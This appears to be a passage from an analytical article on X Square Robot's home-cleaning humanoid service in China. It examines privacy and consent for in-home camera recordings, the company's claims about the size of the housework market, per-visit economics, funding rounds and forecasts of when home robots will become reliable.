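In May, *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026), a monthly review from the engineers' society IEEE RAS, described domestic and industrial safety standards for humanoids as "works in progress". In July, Wang Qian called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate on safety standards and rules for collecting data, as 刘旭强 and 淡忠奎 report in *自变量机器人CEO王潜* (2026). Yang was therefore right if he meant that there was no accepted safety test for AI-controlled humanoids in homes, but wrong if he meant that no safety standard applied to home robots, because companies could already have their robots tested against ISO 13482. 梁, Hu and AFP describe people supervising X Square Robot's machines but don't mention an ISO 13482 certificate.

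### What the cameras record

A cleaning robot may record more of a home than a fixed security camera does, because it moves around, looks into cupboards and holds things up close. Besides faces, it may record medicines, letters and family photographs. Future versions may also record sound, since an X Square Robot engineer told AFP that they will respond to voice commands and chat.

The company's case for its privacy protections rests on what its executives have said and on 梁's report. They answer some of the questions a customer might ask:

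| Question | Company's answer | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| When does the robot switch on? | Only after the customer agrees | Whether it records between chores |
| What leaves the robot? | Only masked data, never raw images | What the masking hides besides faces, if it hides faces |
| Who can see the data? | No third parties | What remote staff see, and whether 58.com counts as a third party |
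| Does the data help to train models? | Yes | Whether a customer can refuse this and still use the robot |

These protections are worthwhile if they work as described. Gan Ruyi told 温沐夏 that the robot itself masks all the relevant data, which is safer than sending raw video to a company computer and masking it there.

Critics object that outsiders can't check any of this. "We don't know where that data is going," Valeria Alessandra Macalupu Chira of Queensland University of Technology told AFP, speaking of home robots in general, and she asked who was looking at it. That question is especially relevant to a robot with remote helpers. If the masking hides the label on a medicine box, the operator may not be able to tell whether the box is rubbish, but a readable label lets a stranger learn what the family takes.

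Masking software also misses some faces. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 324,000 in three hours. If a tenth of those show a face and the software misses 1% of the faces, 324 images will show one uncovered. Those images may well come from a single stretch of about 11 seconds when someone turned sideways or stood in poor light, which is long enough for a viewer to recognise the person.

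Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen researcher who commented on Figure's trial, gave Gong three rules for privacy. Robots should process as much as possible locally, collect only what the task requires, and protect the data with isolated hardware, encryption, access controls and audits. X Square Robot's promise about raw images fits the first rule, but its business is harder to reconcile with the second. A robot needs to see a sock to pick it up, but the task doesn't require keeping the recording, which the company wants because it could improve the next model.

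X Square Robot's *Privacy Policy* covers the company's website. It lists contact details, orders and access logs, but doesn't mention robot cameras. Under the policy, particular products may have their own privacy notices, which the company will provide when it collects the data. Hu reports that the booking page for the cleaning service includes a notice that customers' data will be collected and protected. Customers would also need to know how long the company keeps the recordings and who can open them.

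### What consent covers

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. One is consent, which must be informed, voluntary and explicit. Another is that the company needs the data to fulfil a contract with the person, which could cover the images a robot needs to clean a customer's flat. It would be harder to argue that cleaning the flat requires using those images to train later models.

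The law also limits data collection to the minimum needed for its purpose. A company can't deny someone a service for refusing to consent to data use that the service doesn't need. Customers should therefore be able to choose separately whether to use the robot and whether to allow training on the recordings. The accounts of X Square Robot's service describe only the choice about switching the robot on.

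The law stops applying to masked recordings only if nobody can identify the person or reverse the masking. This standard is hard to meet for video of a home. For example, if the company stores a blurred recording with the booking number, anyone with access to the bookings can find out whose home it shows.

The person who presses the button can't automatically consent for everyone else in the home. The law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's or guardian's consent. Adult guests have to decide for themselves. The law exempts people who handle data for their own family affairs, such as a father filming a birthday party, but the exemption doesn't cover a company that trains its models on a robot's recording of the party.

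Some companies make the customer responsible for this problem. The *精灵未来家隐私政策* (2024), the privacy policy of a smart-home app from Tmall Genie, requires users to promise that family members and other users know about the policy and agree to it. Such a promise does not ensure that visitors have read the policy. X Square Robot's published assurances concern the customer, and it is unclear whether the company uses a similar clause.

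The cleaner may have the least choice about being recorded. A guest can leave and a customer can keep the robot switched off, but the cleaner works near it for three hours at a time, in one home after another. If refusing to be recorded meant losing bookings, her consent would hardly be voluntary.

In *具身智能体数据隐私风险的合作治理* (2025), the legal scholars 李智 and 陈盈盈 argue that robots that combine a physical body with data collection weaken people's control over their information and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. They propose certification, algorithmic impact assessments, binding rules on anonymisation, and permissions that users can adjust as circumstances change. In a home, for example, users could press a button to stop recording when a guest arrives, or bar the robot from the bathroom while someone is in it.

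Chinese law lets people withdraw their consent, after which the company normally has to delete their data. But withdrawal doesn't invalidate what the company lawfully did with the data beforehand. Deleting a recording also doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it, so customers have the most control over whether their recordings are used for training before the robot starts work.

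## Prices, funding and the size of the market

At the launch, Wang Qian also said that housework was worth roughly 20% of GDP and that the market for a reliable household robot was, "in theory", worth the same, according to Aaj TV. In the interview with 赵 and other reporters, he supported the figure by saying that economists had arrived at it in the past and that people spend between a fifth and a quarter as much time on housework as they do at work.

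Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the market value of what a country produces in a year, but it leaves out unpaid housework. GDP goes up when a family pays a cleaner 149 yuan, but not when the family does the same cleaning itself. The claim that housework is a fifth of GDP can therefore only mean that housework would be worth the equivalent of a fifth of GDP if it were priced.

### The value of unpaid work

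Economists usually price unpaid work by multiplying the hours people spend on it by an hourly wage. The result depends on the wage they choose and the activities they count. *Gender Patterns and Value of Unpaid Care Work* (Dong and An, 2015) used China's 2008 time-use survey to estimate the value at 25% to 32% of GDP. *Care work in China* (UN Women and ILO, 2023) gives 22.6% to 32.1% for 2018 and attributes about two-thirds of the value to women.

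Wang Qian's 20% is lower than either range, but it could still be too high for housework alone. Both estimates also include looking after children, helping them with schoolwork and caring for adult relatives, which a robot that takes nine minutes to fold a cardigan is not close to doing.

His comparison with working time also implies a lower number. If people spend a quarter as much time on housework as on paid work, and an hour of each is worth the same, housework is worth a quarter of all labour income. If labour income is about half of GDP, housework is worth about 12.5% of GDP, or 10% if people spend a fifth as much time on it as on paid work. Valuing the hours at a cleaner's wage, which is below average, would reduce the figure further.

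### What households would pay

If housework is worth 20% of China's GDP, which was about 135 trillion yuan in 2024, its value is 27 trillion yuan, or roughly $4 trillion. Even if that estimate is correct, it does not measure the size of the market, which is the amount people pay. Families in Shenzhen can already hire a person for about 50 yuan an hour, but most still wash their own dishes. Many of them evidently value an hour of their time at less than 50 yuan or would rather not have a stranger in the kitchen.

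A good robot would also be cheaper than a cleaner, which is the point of buying one. GigaAI, the Wuhan company that plans a free home trial, found in its own survey that people consider 50,000 to 100,000 yuan an acceptable price for a household humanoid, China Daily reports. A 75,000-yuan robot that lasts five years costs 15,000 yuan a year. China has roughly 500 million households, so if one in ten bought such a robot, annual sales would be

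50 million × 15,000 yuan = 750 billion yuan

That would be a very large business, but it is one thirty-sixth of Wang Qian's figure of 27 trillion. Even if every household in the country bought a robot, sales would be 28% of that figure.

Wang Qian could reply that cheap robots would create new demand, since a family with a robot might have its windows cleaned every week. He told reporters that the market for general-purpose robots can't be measured with simple economic numbers, and he expects basic and premium versions, as with cars. But the banks' forecasts are also far below his number. Barclays estimates the humanoid market could reach $200 billion worldwide by 2035, according to Lim. Morgan Stanley forecasts $5 trillion by 2050, according to China Daily, with more than a billion humanoids in use, 302 million of them in China. If China's share of the money matched its share of the robots,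 its market would be worth about $1.5 trillion, including robots in factories.

### What the robot earns per visit

In March, the cleaning service charged 74 yuan for a three-hour visit by a cleaner and a robot, about half the price of a cleaner alone, Shenzhen Daily reported. By the launch in April, the price was 149 yuan. Lim found in June that the price was the same with or without the robot, and that the company had offered the half-price deal to attract customers.

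What the robot itself earns is the price of a visit with it minus the price of a visit without it:

- In March: 74 − 149 = −75 yuan
- In June: 149 − 149 = 0 yuan

Customers first received a discount for accepting the robot, and later got it at no extra charge. The company hasn't tried charging more for it, so whether customers would pay is unknown. The 149 yuan fee has to cover the cleaner, and an engineer comes too. If the engineer costs 50 yuan an hour, as the cleaner does, three hours of supervision would use up the whole fee. The fee would then cover the engineer only if the robot did all of the cleaner's work.

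The robot would be more economical without an engineer. If it costs 100,000 yuan and makes 500 visits a year for three years, each visit costs about 67 yuan, excluding repairs, transport and remote help. Saving the cleaner 80 minutes per visit would cover that cost and let the cleaner serve nearly twice as many homes. On the visit Lim described, the robot saved far less time than that.

X Square Robot can afford not to charge for the robot's work because the service is so small. 凤凰网 cites reports that the platform offered eight bookings a day and that customers had filled them half a month ahead. At 149 yuan each, those visits would bring in about 435,000 yuan a year before cleaners' wages. The company has raised billions, and recordings of the robot's mistakes in real homes are probably worth more to it than that revenue.

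### Paying families to host a robot

By September, the company was offering to pay households so it could get recordings more directly, according to 凤凰网. They would receive up to 3,000 yuan a month, for at most two months. In return, an operator would bring in a robot and a control desk and work there from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. every day. The company wanted flats of at least 90 square metres, preferably with three bedrooms, a stable internet connection and a lived-in feel.

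Hosting costs the company 3,000 yuan for 300 hours in a home over a 30-day month, or 10 yuan an hour, not counting the operator's wages. The half-price cleaning offer cost it 75 yuan for three hours, or 25 yuan an hour. Hosting is cheaper, and an operator who steers the robot all day should record more demonstrations than a robot that spends minutes planning how to pick up a shirt. But the recordings will contain fewer of the robot's own mistakes and few cramped flats.

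凤凰网 notes that the 149-yuan service had faded from the company's publicity by then, and concludes that robots in homes are currently more a disturbance than a service. The change in who pays whom is awkward for a company that had promised a commercial service. But hosting and cleaning serve different purposes, and a company can pay for demonstrations while still selling cleaning visits. Figures for repeat bookings would be better evidence of whether customers find the robot useful.

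### The money behind the company

On 29 June 2026, X Square Robot announced that it had closed four funding rounds in a row, which valued it at more than 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). The first of the four was the Xiaomi round from April. 凤凰网 gives the history:

| Round | Date | Lead investors | Amount in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | May 2025 | Meituan | Several hundred million |
| A+ | September 2025 | Alibaba Cloud and 国科投资 | Nearly 1 billion |
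| A++ | January 2026 | ByteDance and HongShan | 1 billion |
| B | April 2026 | Xiaomi and HongShan | Nearly 2 billion |
| B+, B++ and C | May to June 2026 | None named | Not given |

Gasgoo's *X Square Closes Multiple Major Funding Rounds, Valuation Exceeds 20 Billion* (2026) reports a further investment of several hundred million yuan in February. In total, more than 30 investors have put in over 5 billion yuan. The later rounds brought in state investors, including the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, and companies with their own uses for robots, such as the carmaker Chery.

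If an investor pays 1 billion yuan for 5% of a company, the company is valued at 20 billion, regardless of its cash or sales. X Square Robot's valuation doubled from 10 billion to 20 billion yuan in about two months, though according to 凤凰网 it still had no mass production or large-scale sales. By contrast, the robot maker Unitree sold more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and had revenue of nearly 1.7 billion yuan. Its stock-market value peaked at about 400 billion yuan, roughly 235 times that revenue. At the same generous multiple, X Square Robot would need annual revenue of about 85 million yuan to justify a 20 billion valuation, nearly 200 times what the cleaning service would earn if every slot were booked.

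X Square Robot could earn money outside the home market. It has pilot projects with a supplier of car seats and interiors and with the delivery firm SF Express. In August, it livestreamed two fixed arms sorting 1,816 parcels in an hour, about 45% more than the hourly average of Figure's humanoids. A video blogger objected that Figure's average came from a 200-hour broadcast, while X Square Robot's broadcast lasted one hour and used simpler machines. Gasgoo also reports a joint venture closer to the home market, with Holike, a home-furnishing company that serves nearly 100,000 renovating households a year. If 1% of them bought a robot, that would be nearly 1,000 sales a year.

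凤凰网 also asks how many engineers each new customer will need. If every new site requires new data and training, the company's costs will grow as fast as its sales, and it will be more like a contractor than a software firm. Wall-B is supposed to prevent this by working in new places without retraining, so the valuation depends heavily on a claim the company has not yet backed with published tests.

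### A crowded sector

爱范儿's *连融 4 轮，投资方群星闪耀，自变量估值突破 200 亿* (2026) counts more than 50 funding deals in Chinese embodied AI in the first quarter of 2026, a record and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The count doesn't include amounts, so X Square Robot's share of the total is unclear. On the same day as X Square Robot's announcement, its rival AI² Robotics announced a single round of nearly 5 billion yuan, also at a valuation above 20 billion yuan. Both claimed to be the first embodied-AI company in the Greater Bay Area, the region around Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Hong Kong, to pass that valuation.

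Wang Qian told reporters in April that the industry had too little capital, not too much. He argued that growth is limited because people still have to help make every machine, and that capable robots would remove this limit by building more robots. He added that his investors don't demand quick returns. But Georg Stieler, the robotics consultant, told Lim that the technology had to improve quickly, "otherwise investors might become sceptical".

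In August, the *South China Morning Post* reported that X Square Robot had filed confidentially for a listing in Hong Kong, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. The company had not commented by 12 August, according to Gasgoo, which also expected a third-generation robot in the fourth quarter. A confidential filing keeps the accounts private until the company publishes a prospectus, which would have to show what it earns. As of early December, no revenue figure or later funding round appears to be public.

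### Free robots and small robots

GigaAI plans a free trial of 100 humanoids. The company's promotional video shows the robot making a bed, frying tomatoes and eggs, cleaning a toilet and hanging out laundry, far more chores than journalists have seen any robot complete in a customer's home. China Daily reports that by early June more than 2,000 people had left messages asking to take part, including a couple aged 75 who struggled with cooking and cleaning. That is more than 20 applicants per robot, but because the trial is free, it is weak evidence of how many would pay 50,000 yuan. There appears to be no public confirmation that the trial has begun.

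Qiyuan Robotics, part of the listed materials company Swancor, is trying to sell robots that do no housework. Its Q1 is 88 cm tall, weighs 15 kg and is meant for company and entertainment, according to China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026). A second model, the T1, changes from a wheeled humanoid indoors to a four-legged machine for grass and gravel. Swancor's chief executive, Tian Hua, says the Q1's small size makes it safer and more approachable. A companion robot is also easier to finish than one that does housework, because its mistakes do less damage. Qiyuan is competing with toys, pets and gadgets, so the value of housework doesn't affect its market.

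A new subsidy in Beijing helps buyers of cheaper robots most. It covers 15% of the price of an embodied-AI robot, up to 1,500 yuan, according to *北京：购买具身智能机器人等10类智能家居产品可享补贴* (董, 2026). The subsidy reaches that limit at a price of 10,000 yuan, so a buyer of a 75,000-yuan housekeeping robot would save only 2%.

### When home robots might become reliable

People in the industry disagree about the timetable, partly because they are predicting different things:

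| Who | Forecast | Reason or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Qian, X Square Robot | Hopes for a "ChatGPT moment" in the physical world in two to three years | Enough data will let robots handle unfamiliar tasks |
| Huang Quanzhou, Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center | Wealthy housing estates and care homes in one to three years, ordinary homes over five years or more | Mass production will cut costs, and an ageing society needs help |
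| Gu Jie, Fourier | Nobody can say whether it will take three years or five | Every family wants something different |
| Georg Stieler, consultant | At least a decade until robots reliably do most chores unsupervised | Too little real-world training data |

At a Shanghai forum in September, described in 中国经济网's *从情绪陪伴到聪明能干，机器人进家庭要几步* (2026), Gu said he expects robots to work mainly in closed, controllable business settings for the next three to five years. Zhu Xing, the head of Robbyant, suggested starting with companionship and simple help, and letting robots spend several years in homes learning the rest. Wang Cong of 地瓜机器人 said that no model could yet do more than one kind of task, so each new job required training another model. That was too pessimistic even then, because Wall-OSS-0.5 had attempted 17 tasks without extra training, although it did badly at several.

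The dispute between Stieler and the optimists largely comes down to how fast failures become rarer. Suppose "reliable" means one failed chore a week in a home that asks for 20 a day. That is one failure in 140 attempts, or 0.7%. Figure's robot, in its trial in 30 unfamiliar homes, failed about 44% of the time. Getting from 44% to 0.7% means halving the failure rate about six times:

| Time to halve the failure rate | Time to reach 0.7% |
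|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 years |
| 12 months | 6 years |
| 20 months | 10 years |

Recent progress has been faster than any of these rates. On the Ember-0 benchmark, the failure rate fell from 80.4% with GPT-6 Astra to 58.8% with its successor two months later, a pace that halves it every four to five months. If that pace continued, robots would reach a 0.7% failure rate in a little over two years. Stieler's estimate of a decade now looks too long if we consider only software.

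The pace may not last, however. Early improvements come from fixing common mistakes, which appear in every batch of tests, while a failure that happens once in 140 attempts takes thousands of attempts to study. Hardware faults, such as the loose wire in Lim's flat, will also count against the target no matter how good the software becomes.
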